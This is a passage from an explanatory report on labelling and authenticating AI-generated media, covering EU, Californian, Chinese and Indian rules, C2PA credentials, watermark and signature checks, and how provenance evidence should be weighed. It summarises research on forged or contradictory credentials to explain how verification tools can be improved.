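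The rules should still improve on what platforms displayed before. A common duty to add signed metadata and watermarks gives platforms more signals to check. The Code's free icons distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified", which addresses the fault in Instagram's original label, where one phrase covered both. User tests in several EU countries found that the added words made the icons clearer.

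Under the Code, a label is meant to tell people that content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. Many participants in the labelling experiments still took a label as a sign that the content was false, and a better icon may not change that.

### California, China and India

Other governments require more of platforms, and California also regulates cameras. The table lists the duties in California's SB 942 of 2024 as amended by AB 853 of 2025, China's labelling measures of March 2025, and India's February 2026 amendments to its rules for online intermediaries.

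| | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Generators: 2 August 2026. Large platforms: 1 January 2027. Device makers: 1 January 2028 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Includes text | No | Yes | No |
| AI generators | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Add visible labels in specified cases, and metadata | Add a visible label, and permanent metadata where feasible |
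| Platforms | Show provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | Check metadata and label posts | Large social platforms: ask users to declare AI content, check the answers and label it |
| Cameras and recorders | Offer a hidden record of the device and time, switched on by default | No duty | No duty |

California's generator rules apply to systems with more than a million monthly users, so a small company can release an unmarked generator without breaking them. The state's platform rules could matter more for the resident's genuine photograph. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, including data showing that a device captured the item. They also can't knowingly strip such data if keeping it is technically feasible. A Content Credential from a Pixel 10 should qualify, but Apple's Reference Image may not, because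 it is separate from C2PA.

China's measures require platforms to show in their labels how strong the evidence of AI use is. If the metadata shows that AI made a post, the platform labels it as AI-generated. Without such metadata, if the user declares AI use, the label says that the post may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being AI-generated. These grades are more informative than a single "AI info" label, although a user's honest declaration can be better evidence than damaged or forged metadata.

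China also lets a user ask a generator for output without a visible label. The provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and must keep records for at least six months. The records help the authorities trace a user but don't help a viewer who sees the unlabelled file.

India's rules, like the EU's, exempt routine editing that doesn't materially change the content. They give large platforms a harder task than the AI Act does by requiring them to use technical measures to check what users declare. When a file has no mark, this check may have to rely on AI detectors, which the EU's experts considered too immature.

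### Proof that something is not AI-made

All these laws require AI companies or users to disclose AI use. Almost none requires anyone to prove that an item came from a camera or a human writer. California's device rule comes closest, but it applies only to devices first produced for sale there from 2028, and owners can switch the record off. Even when the record is on, it supports the claim that a device captured the item, but not the claim that no AI was used.

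A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote an article, even if most companies comply. Suppose AI makes half of new articles and checks find a mark in 80% of those. Of every 100 new articles, checks would find a mark in 40 and none in 60. Ten of those 60, or one in six, would still be AI-made. People trying to deceive readers would probably account for a larger share of those ten than of the 40 marked articles.

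The EU guidelines explicitly say that providers don't have to keep a full history of a file's origin and changes. A photographer who wants to show that a picture is free of AI therefore has to start collecting evidence voluntarily, before anyone disputes the claim. A writer has even less evidence available, because no device signs a sentence when a person thinks of it.

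## Combining the layers when most content is AI-made

The EU's Code of Practice calls for both signed metadata and a watermark in case one is lost. But software usually checks the two separately, so a picture can pass both checks even when the results contradict each other.

### When the signed record and the watermark disagree

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed how easily this can happen in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They sort pictures into four groups by whether they have a valid manifest (C2PA's signed record) and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. They then split the group with both by whether the manifest records that AI was involved.

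| Valid manifest | AI watermark | The researchers' name | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | Nothing about where the picture came from |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | AI was probably involved |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | Somebody signed these statements, and no watermark contradicts them |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | AI was involved, and two separate signals agree |
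| Yes, but it omits AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | The signed history probably leaves something out |

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in the pixels. They signed copies with two manifests. One accurately recorded that an AI model had created the picture, while the other misleadingly recorded only that a photo editor had edited it and left out the field for the digital source type. According to the team, C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI generated a file, so they didn't have to forge a signature or break any cryptography.

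The researchers uploaded the same picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website, once with each manifest. The site labelled the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning in the second case was that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

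Their solution is a joint check that reads both signals and applies the rules in the table. They tested it on 3,500 cases, made up of seven sets of 500:

- pictures with neither signal
- pictures with only the watermark
- pictures with the watermark and the honest manifest
- pictures with the watermark and the misleading manifest
- three more sets with the misleading manifest, which the researchers had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot

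The joint check classified all 3,500 correctly. It counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits matched, and even the most damaged picture kept about 90%.

The perfect score shows that the rules work when the checker knows which watermark to look for and has its detector. The researchers used one generator, one unusually robust watermark and self-signed certificates. Every picture was AI-generated, so the study doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a real photograph. The team also didn't separately test pictures with a valid manifest and no watermark. Calling that combination "authenticated content" is too generous, because a forger can produce it by removing the watermark before signing. Nemecek and colleagues accept that a misleading manifest is arguably more dangerous once the watermark is gone, because the joint check then finds no contradiction.

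The check should also treat a manifest as disclosing AI if it contains any of C2PA's three values for generative AI. As written, it accepts only trainedAlgorithmicMedia. The magazine's photograph with an AI-generated sky would correctly carry the value for composites instead, so the check would label it an authenticated fake.

A contradiction doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose a designer downloads an AI picture from a platform that has stripped its credential, crops it in an editor that supports C2PA and exports it. The watermark survives, but the new credential records only the crop. The designer hasn't lied, but a checker can't tell the file from a deliberate fake. A newspaper that finds such a contradiction should ask for an earlier version of the file.

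Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would catch the designer's mistake before publication, but every editing program would need access to many companies' detectors. Such wide access would also increase the risk of the "oracle attacks" that Young and colleagues warn of, in which somebody learns how a watermark works by repeatedly querying its detector.

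### Which combinations Microsoft considers reliable

Young and colleagues worked through a larger system for Microsoft, in which a watermark or fingerprint can also lead back to a stored manifest. They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce, and found that only 20 justify high confidence. There are two ways to reach it:

- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and its hash matches the file. This accounts for 16 of the 20 combinations.
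- The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This accounts for the other four.

A fingerprint match is never enough on its own.

"High confidence" here means only that the file is the one that was signed and that the signer's statements haven't changed. Young and colleagues would also vouch for the accuracy of those statements if a secure online service had both generated and signed the file. They wouldn't if the file was signed on an ordinary laptop, because the laptop's owner can replace the signing program or get another program to use the key. Phones that support attestation, such as the Pixel 10, are easier to secure.

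Microsoft's procedure stops once a manifest passes, without reading the watermark. A fake like the ones Nemecek and colleagues made would therefore pass with high confidence if the forger had used an editing program with a trusted certificate. The result would be technically correct, because the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but most viewers would take it to mean more than that. Reading the watermark as well would reveal that it contradicts the manifest.

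The second route is of limited use on social media because the hash has to match exactly. A platform's compressed copy of the bridge photograph would fail even if the watermark led to the right manifest. Young and colleagues treat this result as low confidence because someone could have made a small edit that changed the picture's meaning.

They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real:

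- **Real to AI.** Somebody opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change. The editor honestly records the change and adds a watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports that the photograph is AI-generated.
- **AI to real.** Somebody removes the manifest and watermark from an AI picture, then signs it with a stolen certificate and states that a camera captured it. A checker can catch this only if the theft is known and its list of trusted signers is up to date.
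- **Discrediting by copy.** Somebody feeds a real photograph into a generator and gets a similar picture. A detector correctly identifies the new picture as AI-made, and the attacker uses that result to cast doubt on the original.

Showing viewers the original picture and the area that AI changed would defeat the first attack but not the third, in which the detector gives a correct result for a different file. The owner of the real photograph could respond with a signed original if they had one.

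Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators have access to the rest. This would prevent many false accusations but also hide useful evidence. If a compressed AI picture has lost its manifest, a watermark may be the only sign of where it came from.

The recommendation also assumes that checking tools work properly. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, published its report three months before Golaszewski and colleagues found faults in certified validators.

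### What a mark shows when most items are AI-made

How much a signature or a missing watermark reveals about an item also depends on how common AI-made items are. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that AI made 90% of the pictures in a large collection and cameras took the other 10%. Of the AI pictures, 80% have a readable AI mark and 0.1% have a false camera signature. Of the camera pictures, 10% have a genuine camera signature and none has an AI mark. In a collection of 100,000 pictures, that gives:

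| | AI-made | Taken by a camera |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| With an AI mark | 72,000 | 0 |
| Without an AI mark | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| With a camera signature | 90 | 1,000 |
| Without a camera signature | 89,910 | 9,000 |

A picture without an AI mark is 64% likely to be AI-made (18,000 out of 28,000), even though most AI pictures have marks. A picture with a camera signature is 92% likely to be real (1,000 out of 1,090).

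The second figure is fragile. If 1% of AI pictures had false signatures instead of 0.1%, there would be 900 of them, and a signed picture would be only 53% likely to be real. In general, if a is the share of pictures that AI made, s the share of real pictures that are signed and e the share of AI pictures that are falsely signed, the odds that a signed picture is real are

(1 − a)/a × s/e.

With the original numbers, the ratio of genuine signed pictures to signed fakes is 1/9 × 100, or about 11 to 1. When AI pictures outnumber real ones by nine to one, even a low rate of false signing produces many signed fakes relative to genuine ones. Getting more photographers to sign improves the ratio as much as reducing forgery by the same factor.

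The result also depends heavily on the share of AI pictures:

| | AI made 50% | AI made 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made | 17% | 64% |
| Chance that a signed picture is real, with 0.1% false signing | 99% | 92% |
| Chance that a signed picture is real, with 1% false signing | 91% | 53% |

An AI-made share of half is roughly right for new English articles, but nobody has a good estimate for pictures across the web. The assumption that 80% of AI pictures have a readable mark may be too generous. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Rijsbosch's team in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. If only 38% of AI pictures had a mark, an unmarked picture would be 85% likely to be AI-made. The share of AI pictures with a mark is probably higher than 38%, though, because the most popular generators come from large companies that add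 marks. The EU's rules should also have raised that share since the survey.

No good estimate exists of how often people forge camera signatures. An average would be misleading anyway, because a forger will put more effort into one picture of a disputed event than into thousands of everyday pictures. Forged signatures could be much more common among important pictures than across a whole feed.

A joint check would reject every signed picture that also has an AI mark. Using the same numbers, if 1% of AI pictures have false signatures and 80% of those still have their AI mark, the check would remove 720 of the 900 fakes. The remaining signed pictures would then be 85% likely to be real, up from 53%. If forgers always removed the mark first, the check would remove no fakes and the likelihood would stay at 53%.

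### Marking what cameras record instead

If most items are AI-made, it may make more sense to mark the real ones. Young and colleagues predict that attention will move from AI output to validating real recordings, and call "certifying reality itself" a priority. Discussion at an October 2026 summit on media provenance in Tokyo had already moved in this direction. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), writes that people once expected signatures to expose fakes, but that the task now is to work out how to sign real content.

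Others make the same case for different reasons. IPTC reports that Angela Pacienza of *The Globe and Mail* urged media organisations at a summit in Toronto in April to take the lead on provably authentic media. Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026) summarises a speaker who favoured making trustworthy sources more visible over trying to label all deceptive AI content, partly because labels can make unlabelled material seem true.

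Incentives are the best argument for the change. People who want to deceive have a reason to remove an AI mark, and people who run open-weight models can avoid adding one, so AI marks are most likely to be missing where viewers need them most. A photographer with a real picture, however, has a reason to keep its signature.

Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, describe a July 2026 case involving a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. Detection tools eventually caught it because it had an invisible AI watermark. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph to end the speculation, but no tool could prove that it was real. Some tools found no trace of AI, and others gave a low probability of it. A signature from a well-secured camera would have given the office better evidence.

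In the 90% example, AI marks are more useful for filtering a feed, because they identify 72,000 of the 90,000 AI pictures, while camera signatures identify only 1,000 of the 10,000 real ones. Signatures are more useful to someone who needs a reason to believe a particular picture, because a signature raises the chance that it is real from 10% to 92%, while a missing AI mark raises it only to 36%. A missing mark would be as convincing as a signature only if 99% of AI pictures had a readable mark, which is very unlikely with open-weight generators freely available.

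Signatures lose this advantage if forgery becomes common, as the figure of 53% shows. They also work only for recordings. A "human-written" mark would have to rely on the author's or publisher's word, perhaps supported by drafts.

Signing is difficult in practice too. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that an engineer from a North American newsroom described problems at every stage. The software that received photographs deleted their manifests until the supplier fixed it, and the publishing system then deleted them again. Kodera adds that, apart from Adobe Premiere, editing tools generally don't support C2PA, including specialist tools for broadcast news. One long-established news organisation declined to join C2PA because it believed its credibility came from its name and that a second credential might weaken it. This may be reasonable on the organisation's own website, where readers know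 whose work it is, but it doesn't help when somebody copies its logo onto a fake.

### Why Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its photographs

In April 2022, a video with the BBC's logo falsely blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station. IBC quotes Laura Ellis of the BBC as saying "the only thing we could do was tweet denials".

In July 2026 Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, began attaching Content Credentials to photographs on its website, with help from the BBC. Suspilne says it did so because AI can quickly produce realistic pictures and people use manipulated content as disinformation during the war. It also wants its audience to be able to tell its original material from synthetic content, and it hopes to strengthen trust by showing where pictures came from and how its staff edited them.

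With support from the UK's Foreign Office, the BBC's international charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two professional cameras that sign photographs, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). Suspilne also adds a CAWG signature, which names the organisation that published a picture. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026), a draft statement for the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries calls C2PA insufficient without CAWG.

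The two signatures support different claims. A photograph from one of the two cameras can carry evidence for the capture claim. For other photographs, including any that Suspilne signs from its archive, Suspilne's signature is good evidence only that it published them. Evidence of who published a file would still have helped in a case like the BBC's, where people needed to know who had made the video.

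A single publisher can make a missing signature informative by signing nearly all its photographs, which the world's photographers can't collectively do. Suppose, again for illustration, that half the photographs with Suspilne's logo are fakes and that Suspilne signs 99% of its own. If platforms never stripped signatures, an unsigned photograph with the logo would be 99% likely to be fake. If they stripped nine out of ten signatures, that figure would fall to about 53%, barely above the 50% likelihood before checking for a signature. The signatures are therefore most useful on Suspilne's own website, at least until more platforms keep them.

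Some claims about the project go too far. A Suspilne developer says users shouldn't have to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image. But a valid credential doesn't show that a caption is accurate, so users still have to judge Suspilne's reporting. A BBC Media Action director says the system supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's marking duty covers AI output, so signing real photographs doesn't meet it, although the same software could record any use of AI.

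### Witnesses who have no signature

If people learn to expect signatures, they may stop believing honest witnesses who can't provide them. The resident may have filmed the bridge on an old phone or sent the clip through an app that deleted the credential. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data alone can lower trust in an item.

The people who take the greatest risks may suffer most. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified", because photographers going into hostile places deliberately carry cameras without C2PA in case someone uses the metadata to track them.

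While few people sign, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a picture is fake, but it becomes stronger evidence as signing spreads. In the 90% example, an unsigned picture is 9.1% likely to be real, compared with 10% for a picture chosen at random. If 90% of real pictures had signatures, an unsigned one would be only about 1% likely to be real. So as more people sign, a witness who can't sign becomes harder to believe.

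These averages also don't apply to every witness. Even if most photographers sign their pictures, a missing signature is no reason to doubt a picture from a war zone where almost nobody signs. An editor may know this, but somebody scrolling through a feed probably won't.

Careful design could help such viewers. Young and colleagues suggest that, once credentials are common, tools might state that they can't determine an unsigned item's origin. That is fairer than a warning, but it might not be enough. In the German experiment on Instagram posts, labels on some AI images slightly changed how people judged the unlabelled ones. That study tested AI labels rather than camera signatures, and Young and colleagues say the mixture of signed and unsigned media needs further research.

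A newspaper can also vouch for a witness by publishing the video under its own signature. But most witnesses will never get this help because, as Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out, checking is slow and expensive while making fakes is cheap.

More witnesses could sign their pictures if secure signing worked on ordinary phones, offline and without revealing who they were. Young and colleagues want it to be widely available where internet access is unreliable. Until it is, the objection is a strong reason not to treat unsigned pictures as fake. It is a much weaker reason to stop photographers from signing, because the McConnell case shows that honest people also lose when they can't prove a picture is real.

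### The bridge video under two sets of findings

Suppose a newspaper obtains the file behind the resident's video, which has the caption "I was standing right here". Kodera reports that Sony sold the first camcorder to support C2PA in 2025 and has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless cameras, so the resident could have filmed with one of these. The newspaper might get either of these sets of results:

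| Layer | First set of findings | Second set of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The platform matched the account holder to an identity document, and there is no sign of hijacking | The same |
| Device | A Sony camera signed the file, the certificate has not been revoked, and a trusted timestamp reads 2:13 pm on Thursday | There is no camera signature |
| Content | The file is unchanged since the camera signed it, and the available detectors find no AI watermark | A video editor's valid manifest lists only "edited", and a detector finds a company's AI watermark |

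With the first set, the newspaper could justify saying at most that "a camera recorded this video no later than 2:13 pm on Thursday, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the resident's verified account posted a copy." The newspaper would itself have to compare the posted copy with the original, because the platform's compression changes the hash. It should also check whether anyone has reported a fault like Nikon's in that camera model.

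With that sentence, the newspaper isn't claiming that the bridge fell. Princeton CITP's verification report *Holding the Line* separates authenticating an item from establishing that its contents are true. The camera could have filmed a different bridge. It could also have filmed an AI-generated scene on a monitor, so the newspaper couldn't call the video "AI-free" either. The newspaper also couldn't write that the resident was standing there, because somebody else might have held the camera.

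The strongest claim the second set supports is that the named company's AI probably generated or altered at least part of the video, which the resident's verified account posted, and that the video's signed editing history does not mention this. Nemecek and colleagues describe this contradiction. Microsoft's procedure would miss it because it would stop at the valid manifest.

The newspaper still couldn't report that the collapse never happened or that the resident lied, because the resident might have filmed a real collapse, used an AI tool to sharpen the footage and then trimmed it in an ordinary editor. Somebody might also have forged the watermark. The newspaper should ask for the unedited recording and look for other evidence from the river before it publishes.

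The account evidence is the same in both cases, so it can't help the newspaper decide between them, but it does show whom to ask.

### How the schemes compare

In the table below, "good" means a successful check would normally justify stating the claim. "Some" means it supports the claim only alongside other evidence, and a dash means it adds little or nothing. The ratings assume that nobody has stolen a key or taken over the account, and that the checking tool works. For the no-AI claim, the ratings show how strongly finding no sign of AI supports the claim.

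| Scheme | Publication | Personhood | Capture | Integrity | AI-processing | No-AI | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid badge | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Identity document check | Good | Some | – | – | – | – | – |
| Handle on a known domain | Good | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Personhood credential | – | Good | – | – | – | – | – |
| Camera or phone signature | – | – | Good | Good | – | Some | Some |
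| Content Credential with an editing history | – | – | Some | Good | Good, if the AI tool signed | Some | – |
| Publisher's CAWG signature | Good | – | – | Good | – | – | Some |
| One company's watermark | – | – | – | – | Good in pictures, some in short or edited text | – | – |
| AI detector | – | – | – | – | Some | Some | – |
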